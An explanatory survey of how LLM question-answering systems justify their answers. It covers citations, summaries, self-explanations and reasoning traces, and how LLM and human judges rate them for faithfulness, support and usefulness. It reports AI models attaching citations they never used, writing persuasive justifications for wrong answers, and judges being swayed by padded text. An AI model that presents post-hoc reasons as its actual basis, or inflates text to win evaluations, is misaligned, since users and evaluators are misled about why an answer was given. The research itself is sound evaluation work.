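# LLM-generated rationales for answers from question-answering systems: faithfulness, usefulness and how they are judged

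## What a rationale is and what can be asked of it

A question-answering system takes a question in ordinary language and returns an answer. Many such systems now run on large language models (LLMs), programs that learn from very large amounts of text to produce more text. The systems often show a rationale with the answer, meaning any text presented as the reason for it, such as a link to a web page, a quoted sentence, a summary of search results or a paragraph of explanation. People use rationales to decide whether to believe an answer they could not have worked out themselves. Two properties of a rationale therefore matter, and it can have either without the other: whether it reflects what actually produced the answer, and whether it helps people accept right answers and reject wrong ones.

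### From the question to the displayed reason

In an invented example, a parent asks a question-answering system, "Can I give honey to my ten-month-old?" The system retrieves three passages from a collection of documents. A health service's page contains the sentence "Do not give honey to a child under 12 months old" and explains that honey can carry bacteria that cause infant botulism, a rare but serious illness. A parenting blog has "A little honey is fine from eight months and calms a cough". A beekeeper's site describes how to store an open jar. The system gives the model the question and the passages, with an instruction to answer from them. The model writes "No, wait until the first birthday", and the system shows this answer with a link to the health service's page.

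Kim, Nam and colleagues (2024), in *SURE*, describe the usual division of labour. A retriever selects a number of passages from the whole collection, and a reader, here the LLM, decides the answer from the question and those passages. On paper, then, the answer depends on nothing else. In practice the reader brings a third ingredient, which Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, call parametric memory: whatever the model absorbed in training and now holds in its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The documents are the non-parametric memory, which anyone can inspect or replace. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) is the practice of answering from both. In the version that Lewis and colleagues built, the probability of an answer y to a question x is roughly

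p(y | x) ≈ Σ r(z | x) · g(y | x, z)

where z runs over the few passages that the retriever ranks highest, r is the retriever's weight for a passage, and g is the probability that the language model gives to the answer after reading that passage. The formula has a separate term for each passage, so an engineer can at least compute how much each one added to the total. But g depends on the model's parameters in every term, and training therefore shapes the answer whichever passage the model reads. The system could even answer correctly when no retrieved passage contained the answer. Designs that paste all the passages into one prompt, as Kim and colleagues do, lose even the separate terms.

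Advice about honey and infants is common on the web, so a model's training data very probably included it many times. The model could write "No, wait until the first birthday" without any passages, and the parent would see the same thing on the screen.

### What systems show, and when they make it

Six forms of rationale are common.

| Form | In the honey case | When the system produces it |
|---|---|---|
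| Evidence sentence | The health service's sentence, copied word for word | With the answer or after it |
| Citation | A link from the answer to the health service's page | With the answer or after it |
| Generic summary | "The pages cover honey's risks for infants, its use for coughs and how to store it" | Usually before the answer |
| Answer-conditioned summary | "Honey can carry bacteria that cause botulism, so a child under one should have none" | After a candidate answer, sometimes before the final choice |
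| Self-explanation | "I advised against honey because of the risk of botulism" | With the answer or after it |
| Reasoning trace | "The child is ten months old. One page sets the limit at twelve. The blog disagrees, but…" | Before the answer |

*Attribution, Citation, and Quotation* (Schreieder, Schopf and Färber, 2025), a survey of 134 papers, distinguishes citations that refer to a whole document, a paragraph, a sentence or single words. A reader with little time is helped more by a link to the one sentence about honey in a forty-page leaflet than by a link to the whole leaflet. Anthropic's *Citations*, the developer documentation for a feature of the company's Claude models, describes a deployed system that can cite individual sentences. The software splits a plain-text document into sentences, the model writes its answer with pointers to some of them, and the software converts the pointers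 into the exact wording and its position in the document. This design guards against misquotation, but the model still chooses which sentences to cite.

The timing of a citation limits what it can reveal about an answer. *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation* (Saxena, Padia et al., 2025) distinguishes generation-time citations, which a model writes in one pass with its answer, from post-hoc citations, which a system adds or checks after drafting. If a new search fetches the health service's page only after the model has finished, that page cannot have contributed to the answer, however well the two agree. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss et al., 2024) therefore classes citations from a separate later search as unfaithful by design, even if the model was given other passages while writing. Writing citations during generation removes this obstacle but does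 not guarantee that they are faithful.

Answer-conditioned summaries are written after the model proposes candidate answers but before it chooses one. In the method of Kim and colleagues, the model first proposes two candidates, perhaps "no" and "yes, a little". It then summarizes the same passages twice, once in support of each candidate. It marks each summary as valid (1) or not (0), then compares how well the two inform the question, giving 1 to the winner and 0 to the loser, or a half each if neither clearly wins. The candidate whose summary has the highest total becomes the answer. If the summary for "no" is valid and wins the comparison, it scores 2, and the blog-based summary for "yes" can score at most 1. The winning summary therefore helped determine the final choice, although it need not show why the model proposed "no" in the first place. A parent who sees only that summary does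 not learn that the same model also wrote a case for giving the honey. A generic summary, by contrast, covers what the passages contain and is not written to support a candidate.

Self-explanations come from the model that gave the answer. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, argue that a model writes them by the same process that produces its answers, with no access to information about that process, so readers should not treat them as introspection. Any explanation generated after the answer is fixed, whether by the same model or another, is a post-hoc explanation. A reasoning trace comes before the answer and can influence it, but the text shown to users may not be the trace. Anthropic states in its documentation that users see a summary of Claude's reasoning and never the raw text, and Google's *Gemini thinking* describes "thought summaries" as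 an option that developers must switch on. Such a summary may not reflect the trace, which itself may not reflect what produced the answer.

### Justifying an answer and auditing it

People want rationales for two purposes that are easily confused. A rationale can justify an answer by giving readers grounds to believe it, and it can help them audit the answer by showing that it is wrong or that the system reached it through a flawed process.

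A mathematical proof justifies a theorem without recording how anyone discovered it, and the health service's sentence justifies "No" in the same way. It gives a parent good grounds for acting on that answer, whether or not the model used the sentence to reach it. Herrewijnen and colleagues recommend reading self-explanations as arguments for a person to weigh rather than as reports of how the model reasoned.

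An auditor may need more from a rationale than a reader does. A reader may need only the source to find that an answer is wrong, but an auditor has to know what the answer depended on to find that a system reached a right answer badly. Suppose the health service revises its advice and updates its page. A system that reads the page will change its answer, but one that repeats what it learned in training, and attaches the page because the words match, may keep giving the old advice with a link to a page that now contradicts it. An auditor who had checked last year's citations against last year's page would have found them all correct and missed this risk. Herrewijnen and colleagues also want self-explanations to help developers, regulators and affected users examine and contest automated decisions, which takes more than a good argument for the answer.

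### Four properties, one answer

Plausibility is how convincing a rationale seems to a reader. Faithfulness is how accurately it reflects what produced the answer. Jacovi and Goldberg did most to establish this distinction, in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020). They took it from earlier work, including a 2017 paper by Herman, and insisted that researchers state which of the two they are measuring. Two other properties are support, meaning that the cited text implies the statement it is cited for, and usefulness, meaning how much a rationale improves a person's decisions about the answer.

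The plausibility of a rationale depends on the reader as well as the text. Suppose the system answers that a baby should not have honey because a baby's stomach cannot yet break down the sugars in it. Many parents would find this plausible, but a paediatrician, who knows that the danger is botulism, would not. Herrewijnen and colleagues point out that plausibility ratings depend on the raters' expertise, so a rating is hard to interpret without a description of the raters.

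Support, which some authors call citation correctness, is a relation between two texts and does not depend on how the model produced its answer. Researchers check it by hand or with a natural language inference model, a classifier that decides whether one text implies another. The health service's page supports "No, wait until the first birthday" and the beekeeper's page does not, though a parent who never opens the link may find either one reassuring. A supported answer can still be false. If the system answers "Yes, a little is fine from eight months" and links to the beekeeper's page, the citation passes the test, but the advice could make the child ill. A count of supported citations also doesn't show whether they are in the right place. Wallat and colleagues note that an answer can carry several references on words that repeat the question and none on the fact the reader asked for, which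 here is the age.

The word "faithfulness" is ambiguous because part of the literature on RAG uses it, or "answer faithfulness", to mean support. A source can support an answer that the model did not base on it, and this is the case a reader is least able to detect. Suppose the model produces "No, wait until the first birthday" from what it learned in training, then matches "12 months" in the health service's page and attaches the link. The page is accurate, it supports the answer, and the parent finds it convincing, but the model never used it to reach the answer. This is called post-rationalization, which means settling on an answer first and then attaching a reason or citation that did not produce it. Wallat and colleagues, who illustrate the problem with the capital of Germany, count a citation as faithful only if the document also had a causal effect on the statement. By contrast, a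 model that relied on the blog, answered "Yes" and cited the blog has given a faithful citation for dangerous advice.

When a faithful and an unfaithful citation have identical wording, readers cannot tell them apart from the text alone. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that human judgements of an explanation's quality measure plausibility and should not be used to test faithfulness, because people who already understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. They also argue that faithfulness should be treated as a matter of degree. Any explanation simplifies what it describes and will fail somewhere, so evaluations should measure how faithful it is for a particular model, task and kind of input.

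A rationale's usefulness can be judged only by what people do with it. Suppose a system answers ten questions and gets eight right. Without rationales, a reader accepts seven of the right answers and rejects one of the wrong ones, which makes eight good decisions. With fluent rationales, she accepts all ten answers and still makes eight good decisions, but she now accepts two wrong answers instead of one. Accepting a system's answer when it is wrong is called overreliance, and an average over all decisions can hide it. In the honey case, the link to the blog might be quite useful even though the answer above it is wrong, because a parent who sees that the advice comes from an anonymous post has a reason to look further.

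Researchers disagree about whether a rationale must be faithful to be useful. Herrewijnen and colleagues, who use "actionability" for something close to usefulness, hold that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg offer an invented counterexample in which an explanation system highlights words that supposedly mattered to a model's decision. It highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when the model is wrong. Users find the punctuation unconvincing, reject those answers and perform better, although the highlighting never describes how the model decided. The counterexample seems to show that an unfaithful rationale can help. But it helps only as long as convincing rationales accompany correct answers, and users cannot tell when that stops. The concern about acting on unfaithful explanations therefore still applies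 to auditing and to any system that changes after its users have learned to read it.

### Judges, pairs and win rates

Asking people to compare rationales is slow and expensive, so researchers often give the job to an LLM judge, another language model that they ask to score texts or choose between them. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) describes both uses. In either, the researcher may give the judge a reference answer to check against. Scores for single texts tend to be less stable than comparisons when the researcher changes the judge, and they can miss small differences. Comparisons are better at revealing these differences, but the number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of systems.

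In a paired comparison of rationales, the judge receives the question, the answer and two texts, and picks the text that better supports the answer. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) defines the general task as a function that takes an instruction and two responses and returns one of the responses, so the judge has to choose. Zheng and colleagues let the judge declare a tie. They also present each pair in both orders, because a judge may favour a text because of its position in the prompt. They count a win only if the same text wins both times, and treat inconsistent verdicts as ties.

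The win rate is the share of comparisons in which one text is preferred, and it depends on whether ties are counted. If answer-conditioned summaries win 45 of 100 comparisons against generic ones, lose 30 and tie 25, their win rate is 45 per cent with ties included and 60 per cent without them. A reader who sees "60 per cent" but is not told about the ties may imagine a larger gap than the judges found.

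By Jacovi and Goldberg's reasoning, a win rate measures plausibility, whether the judge is a person or an LLM. A judge that sees a question, an answer and two summaries cannot see how another model arrived at that answer. It also cannot check support unless the researcher supplies the retrieved passages.

### Which evidence bears on which property

Wang (2026), in *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation*, proposes that when an LLM accounts for human choices, it should get credit only for the strongest claim the evidence supports. A system does not explain a choice just by predicting it and then giving a convincing reason, since a good predictor combined with a good generator of convincing reasons would do just as well. The same standard suits models' accounts of their own answers.

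Preference tests, with people or LLM judges, show which of two rationales readers favour. Experiments that vary a text's length, position or apparent author show how much of the judges' preference has little to do with content. Assessing faithfulness requires other tests. Intervention experiments change the passages a model receives, or the reasoning it has written, and record whether the answer changes. If someone edits "12 months" to "18 months" on the health service's page and the model still gives the first birthday as the limit for honey, the answer probably did not depend on the page. Prediction tests measure simulatability, which is how well an observer can predict a model's answers, for instance after reading its explanation. A parent who understands why the system advised against honey at ten months should be able to predict what it will advise at fourteen.

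In user experiments, researchers give some people a rationale and others either no rationale or the source passages, then count the right and wrong answers each group accepts. These experiments provide direct evidence of usefulness, but only for the people and questions the researchers chose. Audits of deployed systems measure how well the cited pages support the answers users receive. An audit could find that every citation supports its answer without showing whether the model used any of the cited pages.

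## Preference tests: which summary better supports the answer

A simple way to evaluate a rationale is to ask judges whether it is better than another one. Kim and colleagues did this with the answer-conditioned summaries that their method, SuRe ("summarized retrieval"), produces along with its answers. They published their instructions to the models and the judges, together with many of the summaries, so readers can see fairly precisely what the judges compared. The scores are dated, since a March 2023 version of ChatGPT wrote the summaries and an early GPT-4 judged them, but researchers still run tests of this design.

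### How SuRe chooses an answer

SuRe needs no training, only a series of prompts, and it follows the steps already described for the honey question. From ten retrieved passages the model proposes two candidate answers, and for each candidate y_k it writes a supporting summary s_k. The validity score v comes from a "True" or "False" verdict on that summary alone. The ranking score r comes from the comparison between the two summaries, which Kim and colleagues put to the model in both orders. The answer is the candidate whose summary has the highest total:

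answer = the y_k that maximizes v(s_k) + r(s_k)

If the totals are equal, SuRe keeps the candidate that the model proposed first.

One published example is the question "The concept of micro financing was developed by who in 1976?" ChatGPT proposed Muhammad Yunus, a Bangladeshi economist, and Grameen Bank, the lender he founded. The summary for Yunus describes how he began lending small sums to poor women in 1976. The summary for the bank calls it a pioneer of microfinance and ends by claiming that the bank developed the concept in 1983 and that Yunus did not develop it in 1976.

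| Candidate | Validity v | Ranking r | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muhammad Yunus | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Grameen Bank | 0 | 0 | 0 |

ChatGPT gave no reason for marking the bank's summary "False", but 1983 does not fit a question about 1976. It made this judgment without the passages, which Kim and colleagues leave out at this stage because they found that the passages distracted the model from the summaries. The check can therefore catch a summary that fails to support its candidate, but it could miss an invented date.

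SuRe raised ChatGPT's average exact-match score on four question sets from 26.6 to 31.2 per cent when BM25, a standard keyword search method, supplied the passages. (Exact match is the share of answers that match a reference answer, ignoring capitals and punctuation.) Generic summaries helped much less. On smaller samples from two of the sets, ChatGPT scored 26.8 when it answered straight from the passages, 27.3 when it first wrote a generic summary and answered from that, and 31.2 with SuRe.

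The summaries do not explain all of this gain. ChatGPT scored 29.8 when Kim and colleagues listed the two candidates as multiple-choice options below the passages, without summaries. It scored 28.5 when it chose between the candidates only by comparing their summaries, without the true-or-false check. That comparison is a small preference test, since the model picks the more informative summary. The gap of about one point between the two methods could easily be chance, but these figures give little sign that the more informative summary tends to belong to the right answer.

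### The rationale test

In the slides for their conference talk, Kim and colleagues ask whether the conditional summary is "really a good rationale". To test this, they paired SuRe's summary for each question with a generic one that ChatGPT wrote from the same passages without a candidate answer to support. The judges saw the question, the correct answer and both summaries, then chose the one that was "more informative and plausible" as a rationale for that answer. GPT-4 judged pairs from all four question sets. Seven experts in natural language processing judged 84 pairs from Natural Questions, a collection of real search queries, and could also declare a tie.

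| Judge | SuRe's summary | Generic summary | No winner | SuRe's share of decided comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 37.4% | 30.3% | 32.3% | 55% |
| Seven experts | 43.4% | 26.9% | 29.7% | 62% |

A preference for longer texts is unlikely to explain the result, because SuRe's summaries were slightly shorter (570 characters on average against 600 on Natural Questions). The lead in the experts' votes is harder to assess. Their percentages match 255 and 158 votes out of 588, the total if seven people each judged all 84 pairs. But votes on the same pair are not independent, and Kim and colleagues don't report a margin of error or how often the experts agreed. The preference is probably real, but its size could be quite different in another sample of questions.

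Kim and colleagues' chart shows ties in almost a third of GPT-4's comparisons, although the instruction offered GPT-4 only two choices and the paper says only the experts could answer "tie". The paper doesn't explain these ties, and the notes published with the code only name the file that runs the test. The most likely explanation is that GPT-4 judged each pair in both orders, as in SuRe's ranking step, and that conflicting verdicts were counted as ties. If so, GPT-4 changed its verdict on about a third of the pairs when the order of the summaries was reversed.

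GPT-4 probably did not choose these ties itself. *Chatbot Arena Meets Nuggets* (2025) compares LLM verdicts with people's votes between two chatbot answers. A later model, GPT-4.1, could declare ties but did so on only 4.25 per cent of single-turn queries. As a result, it picked the opposite winner from the human voter more often, 1,102 times against 817 for a method that scores each answer by the key facts it contains.

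The generic summaries were also not fully neutral. ChatGPT's instruction for them was almost the same as for SuRe's and asked for a passage that "can support the prediction about the question", but it supplied no prediction. The experts were therefore comparing a text written for a known answer with one written for an answer that the model had to guess. A plain summary of the passages, with no instruction to support anything, might have done better or worse. Some of the generic summaries also look confused. One, for a question about who raps in Justin Bieber's "Baby", quotes lyrics from a different song and then breaks off into the labels "Prediction" and "Response". Several others open with a stray title. SuRe's summaries often mention a numbered passage and close by declaring the prediction supported, which may well impress a judge who cannot look the passage up.

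### Right answers only, and no passages

Kim and colleagues kept only the questions that ChatGPT had answered correctly with both kinds of summary. They reasonably wanted to separate the quality of a rationale from the accuracy of the answer, but this made the test rather narrow. In their sample of 500 Natural Questions items, SuRe's answer matched the reference on 178, the generic method's matched on 132, and both matched on 84. Some of the remaining answers were correct but worded differently from the reference, many were wrong, and no judge saw a rationale for any of them.

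If SuRe had always chosen the better of its two candidate answers, its average score would have been 40.2 instead of 31.2. So on roughly nine questions in a hundred, the model had proposed the right answer, but SuRe chose a wrong one whose summary scored at least as well. The test left out these summaries, although their readers have the most to lose. Including them under the same instruction would not have helped much, because judges are asked which summary better supports the given answer. If a question asked about feeding honey to a baby and the given answer was "Yes, a little honey is fine", a conscientious judge would have to prefer the summary that argued better for that answer.

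The judges also did not see the retrieved passages, so they could not check whether the passages supported the summaries. One of the published generic summaries credits John Quincy Adams with establishing a national university. Adams proposed one, but Congress never created it. A judge who did not know this would have no reason to mark the summary down, and even a judge who knew could not tell whether the error came from ChatGPT or from a retrieved passage.

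Kim and colleagues did connect the summaries to the passages in another experiment, where they used each summary to pick the most similar of the ten passages and had ChatGPT answer from that passage alone. The exact-match score was 21.4 with passages picked using SuRe's summaries, 19.9 with those picked using generic summaries, and 14.6 with the passage the search program ranked first. Answer-conditioned summaries were thus somewhat better than generic ones at identifying a useful passage. Part of the advantage may arise simply because the summary usually contains the candidate answer and so resembles passages that contain it too.

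### Written to defend an answer, used to choose it

One could argue that SuRe's summaries cannot be faithful, because the model is instructed to write each one in defense of an answer it already has. One could also argue that they are faithful by construction, because SuRe computes its final answer only from the summaries' scores, apart from the tie-break. If the model had marked the Yunus summary "False" and the bank's "True", and had preferred the bank's in the comparison, the answer would have been Grameen Bank.

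Both arguments are correct because they concern different steps. The summaries determine the choice between the two candidates but, as in the honey case, they don't necessarily show why the model proposed those candidates.

Even as an account of the choice, the winning summary is incomplete. A user who sees only that summary does not learn that the other one failed the validity check, which might have been enough to decide the outcome. If both summaries pass and the comparison is split, each scores 1.5 and SuRe takes the candidate that came first, so the user sees a summary that scored no higher than the other. To explain the choice properly, a system would have to show both summaries with their scores, though this leaves open whether seeing arguments on both sides helps people.

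ChatGPT did not always argue for the answer it was given, and SuRe depends on this. When told to support the claim that Mark Saul plays Saul in the television series *Grace and Frankie*, it wrote that nothing in the passages mentioned this and that the prediction was incorrect. When told to support Edin Džeko as a footballer who had scored five goals in one Premier League match, it wrote that he had not, then called him a strong candidate for the feat. The validity check rejected both summaries. A model that followed the instruction more closely might support wrong candidates without such admissions, leaving the check less to detect.

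The generic summaries are at least as likely to have influenced an answer as the summaries the experts preferred. In the method that Kim and colleagues used for comparison, ChatGPT wrote the generic summary before giving any answer, then answered from it. So the summary that the experts liked less was also part of a process that led to the right answer. The experts could not see what role either summary had played, so their votes cannot show which is more faithful.

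### Do LLM judges and people agree?

GPT-4 and the experts both leaned towards SuRe's summaries, but Kim and colleagues do not report whether the two agreed on individual questions. Later studies have measured such agreement more directly, and their results depend a good deal on whether they compare rankings, scores or verdicts on single rationales.

LLM judges seem to be best at ranking texts as people would. In *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (2026), an LLM judge and 16 human experts scored the quality of justifications on a five-point scale, and their rankings correlated at 0.915, where 1 would mean an identical order. But the judge was much stricter, with a mean score of 3.30 against the experts' 4.45. The correlation is also less reliable than its size suggests, because its significance level is what a sample of only about ten items would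 give.

*Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), a small study of reasoning about cases at the European Court of Human Rights, reports a similar result. Three LLM judges ranked the experimental settings in the same order as three human annotators did, but the LLMs' scores followed a shared pattern that the humans' scores did not. The paper warns that "reliability is not validity", because judges who agree may all be wrong in the same way.

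Agreement is weaker on individual rationales. *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* (2026) compared LLM judges with a legal expert on the sufficiency and support of rationales for predicted case outcomes, using 30 documents from the same court. It measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. The better results were only "fair" (between 0.2 and 0.4), and even these are unreliable because there were so few documents. The expert's verdicts were stable across different rationales, while the models' verdicts on the same document often contradicted one another.

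Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, obtained a higher figure on a task with definite solutions. Three LLMs and 19 undergraduates judged whether a model's answers to 40 competition-level mathematics problems were correct. When both groups read the model's justification, the average kappa between an LLM and a student was 0.50. When both saw only the answer, it was 0.07 if the LLMs gave a verdict without reasoning first and 0.48 if they could reason first. Half of the answers were wrong, so these figures also reflect agreement about errors, which the SuRe test could not measure. They may not carry over to summaries of passages the reader cannot see, because the reader cannot check such a summary the way a student can check algebra on the page.

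*On Test-Time Scaling for Vision-Language Models* (2026) shows more clearly what happens when readers lack the evidence. Five annotators and an LLM judge read rationales for answers to 250 questions about images, without seeing the images, and predicted the answer from the text. The judge agreed with the annotators 83.3 per cent of the time, and the paper uses this to justify replacing them with the judge. The judge's prediction also matched the original model's answer 94.3 per cent of the time, although that model was right on only 75.9 per cent of the questions. So on at least 18 per cent of the questions, the judge read a rationale for a wrong answer and predicted the same wrong answer. The annotators also did this, but less often.

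A single verdict may also combine too many qualities. *Rethinking Human Preference Evaluation of LLM Rationales* (2025) proposes replacing "chosen" and "rejected" with twelve separate attributes, including completeness, conciseness, correctness and plausibility. With these, Kim and colleagues could have told whether the experts disliked the generic summaries for their content or for their stray labels. The faithfulness attribute is less helpful. A rationale qualifies if the model's actual computation "or the provided evidence" supports it, so it could be marked faithful on the evidence alone, even if it does not reflect how the model reached its answer.

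### When the judge sees the source

LLM judges are much more accurate when they can see the source. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, gave the same judges the same texts with and without the source documents. On 1,100 claims that people had labelled as supported or unsupported, three judges scored between 0.565 and 0.587 in balanced accuracy without the document and between 0.775 and 0.795 with it. Balanced accuracy is the average of a judge's accuracy on supported claims and on unsupported ones, and guessing gives 0.5. The most expensive judge cost 10 to 17 times as much as the cheapest, but using it did not make up for the missing document.

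One case closely resembles that of a user reading a cautious answer. Someone asked what it costs to add a second floor to a house, and a system replied that the passages did not allow an estimate. The judge read this reply three times without the passages and found no fault with it. When shown the passages, it pointed out that one of them gave a price range per square foot.

Kim and colleagues' judges had the correct answer but not the passages, and Kumar and colleagues' results suggest how much the answer could have helped. On questions with a single right answer, a judge given the reference answer in place of the source scored 0.919, against 0.645 with neither. On news summaries, where many different texts are acceptable, a reference summary in place of the article did not help (0.552, against 0.565 with neither and 0.769 with the article). Judging a rationale resembles both tasks. The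 known answer lets a judge see whether a summary arrives at the right answer, but the rest of the summary can contain errors that only the passages would reveal. A judge may not need the passages in full, since Kumar and colleagues' judge, given only the three source sentences nearest to each claim, about a tenth of the text, found 98 per cent of the errors that it found with the whole source. However, that judge was asked to find errors, not to state preferences, so it is only a guess that the passages would have changed the SuRe verdicts.

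People can also misjudge support when they have the source in front of them. *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (2025) compared human assessors' and GPT-4o's grades for how fully cited passages supported the sentences in RAG answers. The grades matched 56 per cent of the time when the assessors started from scratch and 72 per cent when they edited existing grades, perhaps because editing made it easier to agree with the machine. Most disagreements were about partial support. Another person who regraded the disputed cases agreed more often with GPT-4o than with the first assessor, and careless reading seems to have been one cause.

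A high agreement rate can also fail to show how a judge would treat a bad answer. In *HistoriQA-ThirdRepublic* (2026), a set of questions on French parliamentary debates, an LLM judge with the source documents agreed perfectly with human readers on the answers those readers had marked as correct, but so would a judge that accepted every answer.

*On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, 2026) analysed 12,249 pairwise comparisons between cited answers to scientific questions. The human judges could open the sources, but the four LLM judges could not. For each feature, the study estimated how much an answer's chance of winning changed when its lead over the other answer grew by one standard deviation. A wider spread of sources raised that chance by 1.8 percentage points with human judges and by 5.2 to 7.5 points with the LLMs. More citations lowered it by 3.5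 points with human judges, while the effect varied among the LLMs and reached a 12.8-point drop for one of them. The apparent variety of sources therefore affected the LLMs' choices more than the humans'. The study cannot show how much of this gap came from the LLMs' lack of access, because the two groups differ in other ways and the human judges may not have opened the sources.

### Preferred explanations of wrong answers

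A preference test selects for whatever convinces the judges, and some researchers use it openly for that purpose. *Arguments that Alter Minds* (2025) used one to find the most persuasive rationales for and against a given answer. Four people picked the most believable ones, and GPT-4o's rationales won. They then shifted how plausible both people and other models judged the answers to be.

Zhu and colleagues propose a measure that counts wrong answers as heavily as right ones. They first record whether a rater accepts each answer without a justification. This divides the answers into four groups: wrong ones that the rater accepted (FP) or rejected (TN), and right ones that the rater rejected (FN) or accepted (TP). The rater then judges with the justification, and v for each group is the share of correct verdicts:

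v_bal = ¼ (v_FP + v_TN + v_FN + v_TP)

Someone who accepts every answer scores 0.5, however accurate the system is. A justification raises the score only if it helps people spot wrong answers or accept right answers that looked doubtful.

Zhu and colleagues used LLMs as raters to test an open model, Tulu 3.1, at different stages of its training. One stage was preference optimization, in which a model learns from pairs of responses with one marked as better. Some of the model's wrong answers to school arithmetic problems fooled the raters at first. The raters went on to catch 71.7 per cent of these answers from the model before preference optimization, but only 60.2 per cent from the model after it. Zhu and colleagues suspect that the training made the justifications of wrong answers more fluent and so more convincing. However, the model's wrong answers differed before and after, and the later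 errors may simply have been harder to spot.

*Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares an LLM judge's preferences with people's decisions. Participants used an explanation to help them decide whether a person or an AI had written a text. For AI-written texts, 83.6 per cent of the explanations the judge preferred focused on features typical of human writing. People recognized these texts 37.3 per cent of the time with explanations of that kind, compared with 65.3 per cent when the explanations focused on AI-like features. These accuracy figures are associations and may partly reflect differences in how difficult the texts were.

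## Experiments on the judges: length, order and authorship

A judge may prefer the longer of two rationales because the extra text contains evidence or only because it makes the rationale look thorough. A win rate does not show which reason applies, because two rationales usually differ in content as well as length. Researchers therefore change one feature of a text at a time, keep the rest as constant as they can and record whether the verdict changes.

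### Longer texts with nothing added

Length preference, also called verbosity bias, is a judge's tendency to favour longer text more than its content warrants. Zheng and colleagues tested for it in 2023 with a "repetitive list" attack. They selected 23 chatbot answers that contained a numbered list, had GPT-4 rephrase each list without adding information, and placed the rephrased list before the original, so a list of five items became a list of ten that made every point twice. Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 each preferred the padded version of 21 answers (91.3 per cent), while GPT-4 preferred it for only two (8.7 per cent). The judges always declared a tie between two identical answers.

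GPT-4 mostly resisted this crude padding, but in another 2023 experiment it favoured longer and more repetitive summaries than human judges did. Researchers asked it which of two summaries of a Reddit post better covered the important points. When they changed the prompt to also ask which summary was more concise, the win rate GPT-4 gave the best set of summaries rose from 47 to 54 per cent, closer to the 58 per cent that people gave. But its agreement with people on individual pairs did not improve, going from 70 to 67 per cent.

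### Removing length from a win rate

Researchers can try to subtract the effect of length from verdicts they already have. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, did this for AlpacaEval, an automated test in which GPT-4 Turbo compares a model's answers to 805 instructions with a fixed baseline model's answers. The original scores depended heavily on length. The baseline model scores 50 per cent against itself by definition, but it scored 22.9 per cent when prompted for concise answers and 64.3 per cent when prompted for as much detail as possible.

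The correction uses logistic regression, a standard method for estimating how several factors affect the probability of an outcome. In slightly simplified notation, the probability that a model's answer beats the baseline's is

P(win) = logistic( a + b · tanh(d / s) + c · g )

where logistic(t) = 1 / (1 + e^−t) turns any number into a probability. The term a is the general difference in quality between the two models. The length term contains d, the difference in length between the two answers, divided by s, the usual spread of such differences, and b is how strongly length affects the judge's choice. The function tanh levels off, so a few extra sentences count for a lot at first and for very little once an answer is already much longer. In the last term, g is the difficulty of the instruction and c is how differently the two models cope with difficulty. Dubois and colleagues fit this formula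 to the judge's verdicts, set the length term to zero and average the resulting probabilities over all instructions. The result estimates how often the model would win if its answers were as long as the baseline's.

Suppose two systems write rationales, the quality term is 0.1, the length term is 0.685, and difficulty has no effect. The system with the longer rationales wins with probability logistic(0.785), or about 69 per cent. Without the length term, its probability of winning falls to logistic(0.1), or 52.5 per cent, so most of its lead came from length.

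With this correction, the baseline model's score ranged only from 41.9 per cent with the concise prompt to 51.6 per cent with the detailed one. The score of Claude 3 Opus, whose answers were about two-thirds as long as the baseline's, rose from 29.0 to 40.4 per cent. Across 38 models, the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, where users vote between the answers of two anonymous chatbots, rose from 0.94 to 0.98. Dubois and colleagues report a p-value of 0.07 for this difference, so chance could account for some of it.

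The correction can go wrong when length is related to quality. A developer could truncate a model's answers to questions it handles badly. The regression would then attribute the losses to length, and removing the length term would raise the model's score. To prevent this, Dubois and colleagues penalize large values of b, which makes the regression attribute such losses to the model first. The same problem could arise without cheating. If a system writes short rationales whenever it has found little evidence, their length partly reflects the lack of evidence, and correcting for length would hide this weakness.

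### When a longer rationale is better

A parent who asks about honey might get the single sentence "Honey can make babies ill", or a paragraph that names infant botulism, gives the twelve-month limit and explains why a blog's advice is wrong. The longer answer is better because it gives the parent more to check, so a judge is right to prefer it.

Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, try to separate length from the properties that accompany it. They assume that the judged quality of a response is the sum of its desirability and its information mass. Desirability covers properties such as correctness, consistency and freedom from abuse, and does not depend on length. Information mass is the amount of information in the response, which they estimate with an entropy measure and which tends to grow with length. As a test, they tripled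 the length of each of GPT-4's answers without adding information, by pasting it three times in a row. The tripled answers lost to the originals more often than they won. When they asked for detailed answers instead, the win rate went up.

So GPT-4 did not reward length alone. But an entropy measure cannot determine whether information is relevant or true. For example, instructions for storing an open jar would add to the information mass of a rationale about honey and babies. Hu and colleagues treat irrelevant detail as making an answer less desirable, and answers with such detail did lose in their test. Someone therefore still has to decide what is relevant before desirability and information mass can be separated.

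Their comparison with human raters is more informative. They had GPT-4 answer the AlpacaEval instructions concisely or in detail, and compared these answers with its ordinary ones. In a second version, they replaced the ordinary answers with ones in the same 200-word range as the answer being tested.

| Win rate of GPT-4's answers | Concise | Detailed |
|---|---|---|
| Human raters | 10.8% | 61.6% |
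| GPT-4 as judge | 16.0% | 65.8% |
| GPT-4 as judge, length-controlled by regression | 35.2% | 54.1% |
| Human raters, opponents of similar length | 29.6% | 56.0% |
| GPT-4 as judge, opponents of similar length | 28.4% | 55.4% |

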